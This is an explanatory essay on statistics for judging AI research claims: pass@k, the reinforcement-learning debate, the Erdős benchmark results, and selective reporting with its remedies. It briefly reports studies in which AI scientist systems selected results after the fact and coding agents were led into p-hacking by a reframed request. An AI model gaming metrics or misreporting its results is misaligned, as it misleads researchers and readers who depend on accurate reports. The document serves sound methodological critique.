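A correct result found by luck is still a discovery. Cancelling the 6s in 16/64 is an invalid method, but the answer it gives, 1/4, is right. Similarly, a counterexample refutes a conjecture even if a model found it by mistake. Luck only makes the result weaker evidence that the model will succeed again.

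### The chance of at least one success

If an attempt succeeds with probability *p*, it fails with probability 1 − *p*. When *k* attempts are independent, they all fail with probability (1 − *p*)ᵏ. The chance of at least one success is therefore

pass@k = 1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ.

With *p* = 1% and *k* = 100, this gives 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%.

In practice researchers have to estimate pass@k from a limited number of attempts. The obvious way is to run *n* attempts, count the *c* successes and put *c*/*n* in place of *p*. On average this gives too low a figure, because overestimating *p* raises the result by less than an equal underestimate lowers it. Mark Chen and colleagues at OpenAI avoided the problem in a 2021 paper on models that write code. Their estimator is

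1 − C(*n* − *c*, *k*) / C(*n*, *k*),

where C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* items from *n*. The fraction is the share of all possible groups of *k* attempts that contain only failures. Each group is a fair sample of *k* attempts, so the average over all the groups is right on average, which is what statisticians mean by *unbiased*.

If one of ten attempts succeeds, 126 of the 252 ways to choose five attempts leave out the successful one, so the estimate of pass@5 is 1 − 126/252 = 0.5. The obvious method would give 1 − 0.9⁵, or about 0.41.

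An unbiased estimate can still be very imprecise. With one success in ten attempts, the 95% confidence interval for *p* runs from about 0.3% to 44%, which corresponds to a pass@5 of about 1% to 95%.

### Reliability and cost

Some uses require every attempt to succeed. The probability that all *k* attempts succeed is called *pass^k*. If the attempts are independent and each succeeds with probability *p*, it equals *p*ᵏ. Given *c* successes in *n* attempts, the estimate is C(*c*, *k*) / C(*n*, *k*), the share of all groups of *k* attempts that contain only successes. Nine successes in ten attempts give an estimated pass^5 of 126/252, or 0.5. A system with a true success rate of 90% succeeds in five attempts in a row only about 59% of the time.

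The *expected cost per success* is the cost of an attempt divided by *p*, since it takes 1/*p* attempts on average to get one success. At $300 per attempt, the three measures compare as follows:

| Success rate of one attempt | pass@10 | pass^10 | Expected cost per success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9.6% | practically zero | $30,000 |
| 50% | 99.9% | 0.1% | $600 |
| 90% | nearly 100% | 35% | $333 |
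| 99% | nearly 100% | 90% | $303 |

The last three systems look the same on pass@10. A mathematician who wants one proof may not care which of them to use, but someone who plans to let an AI system run a laboratory unattended should care a great deal.

First Proof (2026), a project that tests AI systems on unpublished research problems, shows how cost can change a ranking. In October, ProofCouncil, a harness built on OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, solved nine of ten problems for $1,888, or $210 per correct solution. Astra alone solved seven for $36, or about $5 each. The two extra solutions therefore cost $926 each. The ProofCouncil run cost as much as about 52 runs of Astra on all ten problems. If Astra had a 5% chance of solving a problem that it missed, 52 independent attempts would include a correct proof 93% of the time.

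Somebody would then have to find that proof among the wrong ones. First Proof's solutions are written in ordinary mathematical prose, and thirty experts spent two days grading the work of just five systems. The project also gave negative marks for wrong answers, to encourage systems to submit nothing when they had no good solution.

### When pass@k misleads

People sometimes read pass@k as a measure of reliability. A system with a pass@100 of 63% may fail in 99 attempts out of 100, and a user who runs it once will probably get nothing. (For a dangerous task the high figure may be the relevant one, since a single success can be enough to do harm.)

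The figure also overstates what a user will get when there is no way to tell which attempt is correct. If one of 100 candidate proofs is correct, a random choice succeeds 1% of the time, the same as a single attempt. Taking the most common answer helps only when the correct answer is the most common, and choosing by a noisy score may select the wrong candidate.

Guessable answers are a third source of inflation. The AIME, an American mathematics competition whose problems appear in many AI benchmarks, has whole-number answers from 0 to 999. A program that guessed at random would have a pass@1,024 of about 64% on every problem.

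### Does reinforcement learning add abilities?

Companies build reasoning models from a *base model*, which has only learned to predict text. In *reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards*, the model attempts many problems, a program checks its final answers, and training makes the outputs that led to correct answers more probable. This usually raises pass@1, the chance that a single attempt is correct. People disagree about whether it also teaches models to solve new problems, or only makes them produce more often the solutions that the base model would have found in enough attempts.

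*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared base models with their trained versions on mathematics, programming and visual problems. The trained models did better when *k*, the number of attempts per problem, was small, but the base models overtook them as *k* rose into the tens or hundreds. On a mathematics benchmark called Minerva, a base model with 32 billion parameters solved about 9% more of the problems than its trained version at *k* = 128. In a separate training experiment, pass@1 on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5%, while pass@256 steadily fell.

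Training can raise a model's average pass@1 while lowering its average pass@256. Suppose a base model solves problem A in 10% of attempts and problem B in 1%, and training changes these rates to 90% and zero. Average pass@1 rises from 5.5% to 45%. Average pass@256 falls from about 96% to 50%, because with 256 attempts the base model would almost always solve A and usually solve B, while the trained model would solve only A.

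Yue and colleagues found this pattern on the AIME, where the base model also solved almost every problem that the trained model solved. They measured the probability the base model assigned to the trained model's answers and concluded that the base model could have written them itself, although this test used only two problems. In contrast, when a small model learned from the written reasoning of a stronger one (distillation), its pass@k rose at every *k*, so comparing pass@k can detect new abilities when training adds them.

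The base models might have guessed the correct answers. To check, Yue and colleagues read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest questions the models had solved, those with a success rate below 5%. The base model produced at least one valid line of reasoning for 24 of 25 such questions in a set of school-level problems. It did so for five of six on the AIME, leaving out one ambiguous case.

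Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, replied that pass@k gives too much credit for epistemic luck. They counted an attempt as a success only if both the answer and the reasoning were correct. An 8-billion-parameter model judged the reasoning, and they checked its reliability by hand. By this measure, a trained 32-billion-parameter model beat its base model at every *k* up to 1,024.

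There is a mathematical argument that rewarding correct answers improves reasoning. Let α be the probability that valid reasoning ends in the right answer, β the same probability for flawed reasoning, and *v* the share of attempts with valid reasoning. The average reward is *v*α + (1 − *v*)β. Attempts with valid reasoning receive (1 − *v*)(α − β) more than this on average, and attempts with flawed reasoning receive *v*(α − β) less. If α is greater than β, training therefore favours valid reasoning.

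That condition can fail on particular problems. Crossing out the sixes in 16/64 always gives the right answer, so β is 1 and training does not favour division. The argument also requires that some attempts use valid reasoning before training, because otherwise there is none to reinforce. It is therefore compatible with Yue and colleagues' main claim, that the base model could already reach the trained model's solutions. *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning* (2026) gives a more sceptical account of what such training does for reasoning. As part of its method, a second model predicts the answer from the question and the written reasoning, which should be easy if the reasoning leads to that answer.

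In the programming experiments of Yue and colleagues, the base models also overtook the trained ones. Guessing is a poor explanation for this, because a guessed program will almost never pass a full set of tests. But other experiments had different results. Wen and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Chen and colleagues in which training raised pass@k up to *k* = 1,024, and the trained model kept its lead on a newer programming benchmark. They also cite Liu and colleagues, who detected new patterns of reasoning after training and suspected that earlier experiments had covered too few kinds of problem and stopped too soon.

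*Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning*, a February 2026 survey, takes a middle position. Training mainly makes a base model succeed more often on problems it can already solve, but it may produce new behaviour near the limit of the model's ability.

The disagreement is partly about how large *k* may be. Yue and colleagues concede that with an astronomical number of attempts, even random text would eventually contain a correct solution. The claim that a base model can "already" solve a problem is therefore informative only if it states the number of attempts. If training raises a success rate from 1 in 1,024 to 1 in 2, it has done nine bits of selection in advance, by the arithmetic used earlier for search. Whether or not this counts as a new ability, it reduces the average number of attempts needed for a success from 1,024 to 2.

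Both teams mainly used models that are small by today's standards. Outsiders cannot run the base model behind GPT-6 Astra, so they cannot check whether it would have solved an open problem in a thousand attempts.

### Sixty-eight open problems

A success on FrontierMath Erdős requires a complete proof that a computer accepts, so a model can't succeed by guessing an answer, and nobody has to pick out the correct attempt from many. Adamczewski and Bloom also fixed the list of problems before testing any model. Bloom, who runs a website that catalogues Erdős's problems, chose 68 conjectures from the 652 problems still open in August 2026. He looked for difficult problems whose solution by a person would merit a paper in a high-level journal. According to Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), which presents the benchmark's first results, he estimated that AI had solved only three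 to five Erdős problems of this calibre before then.

A pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra made one attempt at each of the 68 conjectures, with a budget of $300 per attempt. It resolved two and produced no proof for the other 66. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and 5.1 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol resolved none.

Astra disproved problem 74 in 15 hours for $218. The problem concerns infinite graphs in which any finite part becomes two-colourable once a few edges are deleted. Erdős and two colleagues suspected that such a graph could still need infinitely many colours, however slowly the number of deleted edges grows with the size of the part. Astra showed that three colours are always enough if that number grows slowly enough. Astra also proved problem 126, about the prime factors of sums of pairs of numbers, in 16 hours for $247.

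Adamczewski and Bloom underestimated the cost of Astra's attempts because OpenAI had not yet published Astra's prices. They used those of GPT-5.6 Sol, which turned out to be about half as high, so the attempts that reached the $300 limit had actually cost $545 to $572. Astra also disproved problem 1, but they left that result out of the score because its true cost was $405. They note that the remaining budget shown to Astra during its attempts was wrong, and that it might have paced itself differently with the correct figure.

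The scores probably understate mathematical ability, because a model may find an argument but fail to write it in Lean. Epoch AI's example is the unit distance conjecture, whose disproof took 18 pages in ordinary prose and 1.2 million lines in Lean. But the low scores also reflect how hard the problems are. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports a score of 98% on FrontierMath Tier 4, a benchmark of very difficult problems with known answers.

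These scores are imprecise estimates of how often each model would solve problems like these. Two successes in 68 give a 95% interval of about 0.4% to 10% for Astra, and no successes in 68 give an interval from zero to about 5% for each of the other models. One run per model is not enough to be confident that Astra was better than any particular one of the others.

### What one success in three establishes

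Adamczewski and Bloom then gave Astra more attempts at the same problems, often with larger budgets and a different harness configuration. They stress that these results are not a benchmark score. Counting the original run, Astra resolved five conjectures at least once. The exact 95% intervals below are calculated as if the attempts at each conjecture were equivalent, which is only roughly true.

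| Problem | Result | Successful attempts | 95% interval for the success rate | Cost of each success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 74 | Disproved | 6 of 6 | 54% to 100% | $47 to $271 |
| 126 | Proved | 4 of 4 | 40% to 100% | $154 to $249 |
| 1 | Disproved | 2 of 4 | 7% to 93% | $405 and $1,384 |
| 548 | Proved | 1 of 3 | 1% to 91% | $363 |
| 571 | Proved | 1 of 3 | 1% to 91% | $617 |

Sampling luck is a poor explanation for Astra's results on problems 74 and 126. Astra solved both problems on every attempt, and each of the ten successes cost less than $300. The repeated attempts also make the comparison between models more convincing. On problem 74, Astra succeeded in all six of its attempts, while the other four models tried once each and failed. If all five models had the same chance of success, there would be a 1 in 210 chance that the six successes in these ten attempts would all be Astra's.

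One success in three attempts is weak evidence of how often Astra can solve a problem. The 95% confidence interval for the true success rate runs from 0.84% to 90.6%. At the lower rate, three attempts would still produce at least one success 2.5% of the time. At the upper rate, they would produce at most one success 2.5% of the time. The problem could therefore be one that Astra almost never solves or one that it solves nine times out of ten.

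Astra's attempts at other conjectures also give reason to suspect that the true rates for problems 548 and 571 are well below a third. Astra completed 172 attempts at 56 other conjectures, between two and five at each, and resolved none. Including problems 548 and 571, it succeeded in two of 178 attempts, or about 1.1%. If Astra had a 1% chance of success on each attempt at all 58 conjectures, three attempts at each would be expected to resolve one or two by luck, and each of those would show one success in three. The real rates probably differ from problem to problem, but there are too few attempts to show which problems Astra finds easier.

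The successes on problems 1, 548 and 571 each cost more than $300, so an attempt under the benchmark's rules would have stopped before reaching any of them. As with h1's longer single attempts, the larger budget may have led to successes that another seed would not have.

Measuring a success rate near one third to within 10 percentage points takes about 85 attempts. If each attempt cost as much as the successful one at problem 571, measuring the rate for one conjecture would cost about $52,000. This is one reason so few reports of AI discoveries include a success rate.

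The average cost of a resolution can also differ greatly from the cost on a particular problem. Adamczewski and Bloom estimate an expected cost of about $10,000 per resolution in the benchmark run, which is $300 divided by the 3% success rate. Yet Astra's successes cost an average of $159 on problem 74 and $211 on problem 126, with no failed attempts on either. The rest of the $10,000 pays for attempts at conjectures that Astra did not solve. Computing for all attempts cost over $220,000, or at least $44,000 for each of the five conjectures resolved.

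From an initial comparison of the repeated proofs, Adamczewski and Bloom believe that the six disproofs of problem 74 contain three distinct arguments, as do the four proofs of problem 126, while the two disproofs of problem 1 are essentially the same. Finding several distinct arguments for a result makes it less likely that success depended on one lucky idea.

By 29 October 2026, Epoch AI, which runs the benchmark, had recorded solutions from any source to 17 of the 68 problems, including the five above. Many came from the more than 700 proofs OpenAI released earlier that month, which were produced by an internal model, according to OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*. This total cannot be treated as a score of 25%, because the solutions did not follow the benchmark's rules on budget and number of attempts.

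### Attempts that fail together

The formula for pass@k assumes that one failure gives no information about the next attempt. This is true for fresh runs of the same model on the same problem if one already knows *p*, the chance that a single attempt succeeds. People normally don't know *p*, so each failure is evidence that it is low.

Suppose a model has a 10% chance per attempt of solving one in ten of the problems in a collection, and can never solve the rest. A single attempt at a randomly chosen problem succeeds 1% of the time, as in the first example of pass@k. But 100 attempts at that problem succeed about 10% of the time instead of 63%, because repetition doesn't help on nine problems out of ten. After 20 failures, the chance that the problem is solvable has fallen from 10% to about 1.3%, so it may be time to change the approach.

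Runs can also share a cause of failure outside the model. A misleading prompt or a theorem missing from the Lean library can make every attempt fail, no matter how many seeds one tries.

Models tend to solve the same problems, which limits the benefit of switching to another model. Epoch AI's *New record on FrontierMath Tier 4* reports that GPT-5.2 Pro solved 15 of the benchmark's 48 problems, including 11 of the 13 that earlier models had solved between them. If its successes had been unrelated to theirs, the expected overlap would have been about four. Some of the excess is due to certain problems being easier for all models.

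Models also tend to propose similar hypotheses. In *Agentic AI Scientists Are Not Built For Autonomous Scientific Discovery*, Bisht, Kumar and colleagues (2026) gave 12 models from Anthropic, Google, Moonshot AI and OpenAI the full text of 102 papers, 50 on materials science and 52 on biology. Each model proposed ten new hypotheses extending each paper. They converted every hypothesis into a vector, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and measured how similar the vectors were on a scale where 1 means they point in the same direction.

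For the materials papers, hypotheses from the same model had an average similarity of 0.72, compared with 0.64 for hypotheses from different companies' models. For the biology papers, the figures were 0.76 and 0.69. Bisht and colleagues also calculated the effective number of distinct hypotheses in a set of ten, which would be one if all ten were identical and ten if they had nothing in common. In materials science, this number was 2.9 for ten hypotheses from one model and only 3.6 for ten from ten different models. In biology, it rose from 2.6 to 3.1.

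Some similarity is unavoidable when every hypothesis has to extend the same paper. Two hypotheses can also use similar wording and name the same material, yet predict opposite effects. Bisht and colleagues suspect that training on human preferences pushes models towards familiar ideas. Overlapping training data could have the same effect, and the experiment does not separate the two causes.

Ten models are a poor substitute for ten independent researchers. If they all propose the same hypothesis, they may all be repeating an assumption common in the literature. If they all fail to solve a problem, a person with a different approach may still find it easy.

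## Selective reporting and unreported failures

Adamczewski and Bloom counted all of Astra's failures, but most announcements of AI discoveries mention only successes. Readers can draw the wrong conclusion from such announcements even when every statement is true.

### Problems, attempts and analyses

People who report results can choose which problems to announce, which attempts to show, and which analysis or metric to report. Suppose a company runs its system five times on each of 200 open problems, at $50 per attempt. The system solves ten, each in only one of its five attempts.

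The company announces that its system has solved ten open problems. This is true, but the company leaves out the 190 problems the system failed to solve, so readers may assume a success rate far above the real 5%. The company also says, truthfully, that each solution took one session and cost $50, and it publishes the transcripts of those ten sessions. But the system made 1,000 attempts, of which only 1% succeeded, and together they cost $50,000, or $5,000 per solved problem. Finally, the company compares the system with last year's model on complete solutions, partial credit from expert graders and proof length. The two models tie on the first two measures, so the company reports only that the new one writes shorter proofs.

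OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, a post from August 2026, is an example of the first kind of selection. OpenAI presented "a selection of ten results" from an internal version of Astra, including a construction of non-sofic groups, whose existence had been a central open question in group theory. It estimated that the tokens needed to find the ten solutions would have cost about $2,000. The post does not give the number of problems the model attempted, so readers cannot work out the cost of the whole search. If the model attempted only these ten problems, the total was about $2,000, or $200 per solution. If it succeeded on about 9% of its problems, as in OpenAI's October release, and each failure also cost $200, then the ten solutions came from about 108 problems and the total was about $21,500.

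OpenAI said more about its targets in September, when its agents resolved the Navier–Stokes problem, a question about the equations of fluid flow and one of the seven $1 million Millennium Prize problems. *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (Willison, 2026) quotes the company's account that it had given the model every open Millennium problem and "a few other high-impact problems". Readers therefore know that Navier–Stokes was one target among several.

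Selective reporting can also happen without anyone intending it. Suppose 5,000 people each give a model one open problem that it has a 0.1% chance of solving. About five will succeed and post the proof online, while the others will have no proof to post. Even if each of the five describes everything they tried, someone who reads only their posts will greatly overestimate how often the model solves such problems.

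### Multiple testing and the winner's curse

In experimental science, selective reporting can make a false result look true. Many fields call a result statistically significant if data at least as extreme would occur no more than 5% of the time when there is no real effect. A researcher who runs 20 independent tests of effects that don't exist has a 64% chance (1 − 0.95²⁰) of getting at least one significant result. If the researcher publishes only the significant results, the paper's conclusion will be false even though its statistics were calculated correctly.

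The Bonferroni correction, a standard method, divides the significance threshold by the number of tests. With 20 tests, each has to be significant at the 0.25% level, and the chance of at least one false positive falls to 4.9%. Readers can apply this correction themselves only if they know how many tests were run.

The tests can all use the same data. A researcher who can choose between three outcomes, two ways of treating outliers and four sets of control variables has 24 possible analyses. Because these analyses overlap, the chance of at least one false positive is lower than for 24 independent tests, but still usually well above 5%. *P-hacking* means trying such variations until one is significant, then reporting it as if it had been planned from the start.

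A similar problem affects anyone who picks the highest of many noisy scores. Suppose 100 methods are equally good and would each score 70 on an infinitely long test. On a real test, chance moves each score up or down with a standard deviation of 2 points. The highest of the 100 scores is on average about 2.5 standard deviations above the mean, so the apparent winner scores about 75, which is 5 points too high. This is the *winner's curse*, a term from auctions, where the highest bidder tends to be the one who most overestimated the value of the prize.

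The exaggeration in the winner's score grows slowly with the number of candidates, from about 3 points for the best of 10 methods to 6.5 for the best of 1,000. Testing the winner again on fresh questions removes the bias, because the luck that helped it win does not carry over.

Selection is still useful if the methods really differ, but it exaggerates the winner's lead. If their true quality also varies with a standard deviation of 2 points, the highest scorer of 100 will be about 7 points above the average, and about half of that lead will be real.

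A proof checker such as Lean does not make random errors, so discarding 999 failed proofs does not make the one that passes any less correct. In formal mathematics, selective reporting distorts what people believe about the system, such as its success rate and cost, while in noisy experiments it can also distort what they believe about the result.

### Choosing agents by noisy scores

Gideoni and colleagues observed the winner's curse in an experiment on automated agent design. A language model wrote harnesses that answer AIME questions by calling a small model, GPT-4.1-nano, several times. Such a harness might prompt the small model for a solution, then for a criticism of it, then for a corrected version. Each search method kept the harness that scored highest on the validation set, the 2024 competition. Gideoni and colleagues then tested that harness on the 2025 competition, which had not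 been used to select it.

They compared three ways of searching for a harness. ShinkaEvolve evaluated about 60 harnesses and independent sampling evaluated 50. ADAS, an earlier system for designing agents, made up to 90 evaluations, including repeats for debugging. The control was a harness that needs no search and simply sends GPT-4.1-nano the same question five or ten times and returns the most common answer.

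All three searches produced harnesses that did worse than the majority vote on the 2025 questions. The harnesses' accuracy fell by more than 10% between validation and test, while the majority vote's fell by about 5%. The 2025 competition was probably harder, which would explain why accuracy fell for all the methods, but not why it fell more for the harnesses found by search.

The winner's curse is about the right size to explain the difference. Each score came from asking every question three times. Gideoni and colleagues estimate that more than 60 repetitions would be needed to reduce the standard deviation of a typical score to half a point. Since this kind of noise shrinks with the square root of the number of repetitions, three repetitions leave a standard deviation of about 2.2 points. The best of 50 equally good harnesses would then score about 5 points too high. Adding the 5 points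 that majority voting lost gives a drop of about 10, if the reported percentages are points of accuracy. The calculation is rough because the harnesses were not all equally good.

When Gideoni and colleagues evaluated the chosen harnesses again with ten repetitions, the validation scores fell and the ranking of the search methods changed. Independent sampling had seemed to be the best of the three, but with the better measurements, a run of the harness from ShinkaEvolve had a 49% chance of beating a run of the harness from independent sampling, which is practically a tie.

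Measuring every candidate 60 times would cost more than 20 times as much. Gideoni and colleagues instead recommend measuring all candidates roughly at first, then measuring the top 20% carefully, which they estimate costs half as much as measuring all of them carefully. They also suggest comparing how often a single run of one harness beats single runs of all the others, because one very lucky run can raise an average. With both changes, independent sampling found a harness better than any from the earlier searches. In this experiment, that harness performed only about as well as the control, a majority vote over ten answers.

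### Selection inside automated research

In that experiment, people designed the evaluation and could repeat it. An *AI scientist* system carries out a whole project, from hypothesis to finished paper, so it may make all three selections before a person sees anything. In *The More You Automate, the Less You See* (2025), Ziming Luo, Atoosa Kasirzadeh and Nihar Shah tested two open-source systems, Agent Laboratory and The AI Scientist v2, for four faults: choosing unsuitable benchmarks, letting test data leak into training, misusing metrics, and selecting results after the fact. They found several of these faults, with varying severity.

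A system selects after the fact if it trains several models, looks at their scores on the test set and reports the best as if it had chosen that model beforehand. The test set then serves as another validation set, and the best score tends to overstate the model's performance, an effect known as the winner's curse. Every number in the paper may be correct even though the paper doesn't disclose the selection. One way to detect it is to rerun the system with the test scores swapped between the candidates and everything else unchanged. If the system doesn't use the test scores to choose, it should report the same model.

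Luo and colleagues also found that an auditor can detect these faults far more effectively with access to the code and logs of the whole workflow than with the final paper alone. They recommend that journals and conferences require the code and logs for AI-generated research.

A person may also ask an agent to report results selectively. In *Do Claude Code and Codex P-Hack?* (2026), Samuel Asher, Andrew Hall and colleagues gave coding agents from Anthropic and OpenAI data from published political-science studies that had found little or no effect. The agents generally resisted open requests to produce a significant result. But when the researchers framed the request as a way to report uncertainty by finding the upper end of the plausible estimates, the agents tried many analyses and returned a large estimate.

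Running many analyses is good practice if the researcher reports the whole range of results. It becomes p-hacking when the researcher reports only the largest estimate. The agent may not control which results are reported, so its refusal to p-hack gives limited protection. Agents also make p-hacking much faster, because they can write and run 24 versions of an analysis in minutes, which might take a person days.

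### Seven hundred Erdős problems

*Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini* (Feng, Trinh and colleagues, 2026) gives an unusually full account of failures. Between 2 and 9 December 2025, the team ran Aletheia, a Google DeepMind research agent built on Gemini Deep Think, on all 700 Erdős problems then marked as open on Bloom's website. Aletheia, which includes a verifier that judges proofs written in ordinary language, returned 212 responses as possibly correct.

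Mathematicians who mostly worked in other areas then quickly screened the 212 responses, which left 27 candidates for specialists to examine closely. Twelve responses remained ambiguous, for instance because the question was open-ended. Of the other 200, 137 had fundamental flaws and 63 were technically correct. But 50 of those 63 answered a question that Erdős had not meant to ask, and often a trivial one. Some of the listed problem statements contained mistakes or omissions. More often, Aletheia had misinterpreted an ambiguous term because nobody had given it the definitions used on the website.

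That left 13 responses that correctly addressed the intended question. Eight of them turned out to have solutions in the existing literature, and five seemed to be new. Only two of the five settled a whole problem, while the other three answered one part of a problem with several parts. The same week of work therefore supports several success rates:

| What counts as a success | Count | Rate |
|---|---|---|
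| A technically correct response, among those graded | 63 of 200 | 31.5% |
| A correct response to the intended question, among those graded | 13 of 200 | 6.5% |
| A correct response to the intended question, among all problems | 13 of 700 | 1.9% |
| A seemingly new solution to a problem or part of one | 5 of 700 | 0.7% |
| A seemingly new solution to a whole problem | 2 of 700 | 0.3% |

All of the rates are accurate, though the highest is about 110 times the lowest. Feng and colleagues put 6.5% in their table of results. As an estimate of the chance that Aletheia can solve an open problem, that figure is far too high, because it leaves out the 488 problems on which no response passed the verifier. It is useful to a mathematician reading the responses that pass, who will find one meaningful answer in about 15. The count of 13 may also slightly understate what Aletheia found, since people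 did not grade any response that its verifier had rejected.

The number of solutions the team considered new fell from nine to five as it searched the literature and consulted outside experts. *Towards Autonomous Mathematics Research*, a longer paper on Aletheia from February 2026, gives the number as four. If the team had announced each result as soon as it seemed new, the public would have heard about all nine, and some readers would have missed the corrections.

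Experts consulted by Feng and colleagues judged that none of the five remaining solutions would merit a research paper by itself, and that some were at the level of exercises for graduate students. On Tao's advice, Feng and colleagues emphasised the failures, which they used to question the common claim that AI is accelerating science. The evidence for that claim is usually cases where AI did a task faster than a person would have. It leaves out the hours people spent checking wrong proofs, fixing subtle errors and searching for earlier solutions. In their project, the most work went into searching the literature and checking that each answer addressed the intended question.

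### Nine statements, four problems

With formal proofs, nobody has to read 137 flawed arguments, but counting the successes is still difficult. AlphaProof Nexus, the Google DeepMind system that cost more than h1 on five Erdős problems, attempted all 353 Erdős statements that volunteers and researchers had by then written in Lean in a public collection, and resolved nine (2.5%). Google DeepMind reported how many statements it attempted and had not picked them for this test, so the difficulty does not come from the selection of problems.

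One problem can have several Lean statements, because some problems have several parts and the collection also includes weaker and stronger variants that mathematicians have discussed. Adamczewski and Bloom traced the nine statements back to seven problems, and they consider four of these (26, 125, 152 and 846) unambiguously resolved. For problem 26, the system disproved a weaker variant, which is a stronger result than disproving the original.

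The other three are less clear. Problem 741 uses the word "density", which has several technical meanings. AlphaProof Nexus disproved the statement under one meaning and proved it under a second, while a third version remains open. Bloom's website now marks the problem as solved. The system settled two of the three parts of problem 12 and only a variant of problem 138, although Erdős had posed that variant himself. Both problems remain open.

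The result can therefore be reported as nine resolved statements, seven problems with any progress, five problems that the website marks as solved, or four problems resolved without qualification. A success rate for problems should use the number of problems as its denominator, not 353, because the 353 statements belong to a smaller number of problems.

### What OpenAI disclosed in October

The Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence (AGMAI) published advice about reporting failures in *Responsible Release of AI-Generated Mathematics* (2026), one week before OpenAI's October 2026 release. The group's nine members include the Fields Medalists Timothy Gowers, Martin Hairer and Edward Witten. OpenAI had approached some of them about an external advisory board, but they decided to create an independent group instead, and they accept no payment for the work. Before making its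 recommendations, the group asked mathematicians how companies should publish AI-generated results and received over 600 replies.

| What AGMAI recommended | What OpenAI released |
|---|---|
| The number of comparable problems the model failed to solve | A total of about 4,000 problems attempted, with results on 372 |
| The prompts for each result | Prompts for ten results |
| A chain of thought for each result, in summary if necessary | Summaries for ten results |
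| The time and estimated cost of each result | Estimates in terms of ChatGPT Pro use, averaging about three hours per result |
| The name of the model | "An internal frontier model" |
| Formal proofs as far as possible | Complete Lean proofs for 42% of the results |

The group had also asked companies to stop testing advanced mathematical problems on proprietary models. TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026) reports that OpenAI declined, saying it needs such tests to develop tools for scientists.

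The release made the selection of problems much more visible, but did less to reveal the selection of attempts. The figure of 4,000 is the number of problems, not attempts. Dent (2026), in *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*, reports OpenAI's statement that most results came from a single prompt to a single agent. This describes only the successful attempts, so OpenAI could have made one attempt per problem, or sent the same prompt to twenty agents and published the one good answer.

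According to OpenAI, the average result used the equivalent of about three hours of ChatGPT Pro, but this figure also leaves out the failures. If each failed problem also took three hours, the whole project used 12,000 hours, or about 32 per published result. The real figure could be higher, since a failed attempt often continues until its budget runs out. The most famous result in the collection, which confines the zeros of the Riemann zeta function to a narrower strip, did not come from the standard procedure, and Leech and colleagues infer that it took far more than three hours.

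Even the number of successes depends on what is counted. TechSpot reported 722 papers in its headline, but these concern 372 problems, of which OpenAI counted about 234 as fully solved. Four days after the release, Leech and colleagues noted that OpenAI had withdrawn three proofs and repaired 14 others. They consider this normal for research mathematics.

They also point out that an earlier OpenAI announcement gave a success rate of 45%, compared with about 9% in October. A success rate depends on the list of problems, and a company can raise it by choosing an easier list, so the difference need not mean that the model got worse or that either figure was wrong. This is why AGMAI also asks companies to explain how they chose the problems.

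### Lists, registers, plans and logs

A *fixed problem list* prevents people from choosing the problems after seeing the results. It works best when someone other than the system's developer writes it. FrontierMath Erdős and First Proof are two such lists. OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) reports that in February 2026 the company ran an internal model on all ten First Proof problems and shared its attempts.

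The rules must also limit the number of attempts per problem, because a list of problems doesn't do so by itself. A company could also run its model on thirty lists and report only the five with the best scores. A list also becomes less useful once people have published solutions to some of its problems, because a model may have learned them.

An *attempt register*, similar to the registers used for clinical trials, would cover work outside any benchmark. Since 2005, leading medical journals have required researchers to register a trial before enrolling the first patient, so anyone can look for registered trials that never led to a paper. A register for AI research would record the problem, the model, the budget and the starting time before each attempt, and the outcome afterwards. A harness could write these entries automatically with almost no extra work.

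A company may not want competitors to see which problems it is working on. It could instead publish a cryptographic hash of each entry, a short string that reveals nothing useful about the text but changes if anyone alters it. When the project ends, the company must publish all the entries so that outsiders can check them against the hashes. If it publishes 50 hashes but only three entries, it is still reporting selectively, but everyone can see that 47 entries are missing.

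How complete a register is depends on how well registration is enforced. Medical journals can enforce it by refusing to publish unregistered trials, but AI companies can avoid such a rule by publishing on their own websites. An auditor with access to a company's computing records could check them for large runs missing from the register.

*Preregistration* fixes the analysis in advance, including the hypothesis, the main metric, the rules for excluding data and the point at which to stop. It is the most direct remedy for p-hacking and for choosing a metric after the fact. It adds little when the outcome is a formal proof, because Lean already fixes the criterion for success. An AI agent could, within minutes, analyse the data, see the outcome and write a convincing "advance" plan. An outside party should therefore hold the plan, and the agent should get the test data only after it has deposited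 the plan.

Luo and colleagues found that full logs let auditors see choices that they can't see in the final paper. In *From Solvers to Research*, Jiang, Liang and colleagues (2026) argue that evaluations of AI mathematics should cover the whole workflow, including the configuration of the model and tools, the resources used and every human intervention. They distinguish between rebuilding a formal proof, rerunning the process that produced it and independently reconstructing its argument. Rebuilding a proof in Lean confirms that it is correct, but only rerunning the process can reveal how often the process fails.

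Logs have practical limits. A single long session can produce millions of tokens, so people will need programs to search the logs, and those programs make mistakes. Companies also regard their prompts and harnesses as trade secrets. More importantly, a complete log of a successful attempt doesn't record the attempts that ran separately and failed. Auditors need a register of all attempts to know which logs to ask for.

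None of these four remedies corrects the score of a candidate that has already won by luck. For noisy measurements, Gideoni and colleagues recommend retesting the selected candidate several times and reporting confidence intervals. They also want anyone who claims a scientific discovery to disclose the search setup and the expert knowledge in the prompts.

### When failures can stay unreported

Many researchers would object that exploratory work has never required a full account of failures. Mathematicians don't publish the failed approaches that preceded a proof, and few people would read them. A chemist may try dozens of reactions informally before designing a proper experiment. If people and companies had to document every abandoned idea, they might explore less.

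The objection is right when the claim concerns only the object found and the verifier is nearly perfect. In August, OpenAI did not need to list its failures to establish that non-sofic groups exist. The objection also holds for noisy research if the exploration only suggests a hypothesis, which the researcher then tests on fresh data with a plan fixed in advance. That test has a 5% false-positive rate however many ideas came before it, provided the researcher runs only one such test or reports them all.

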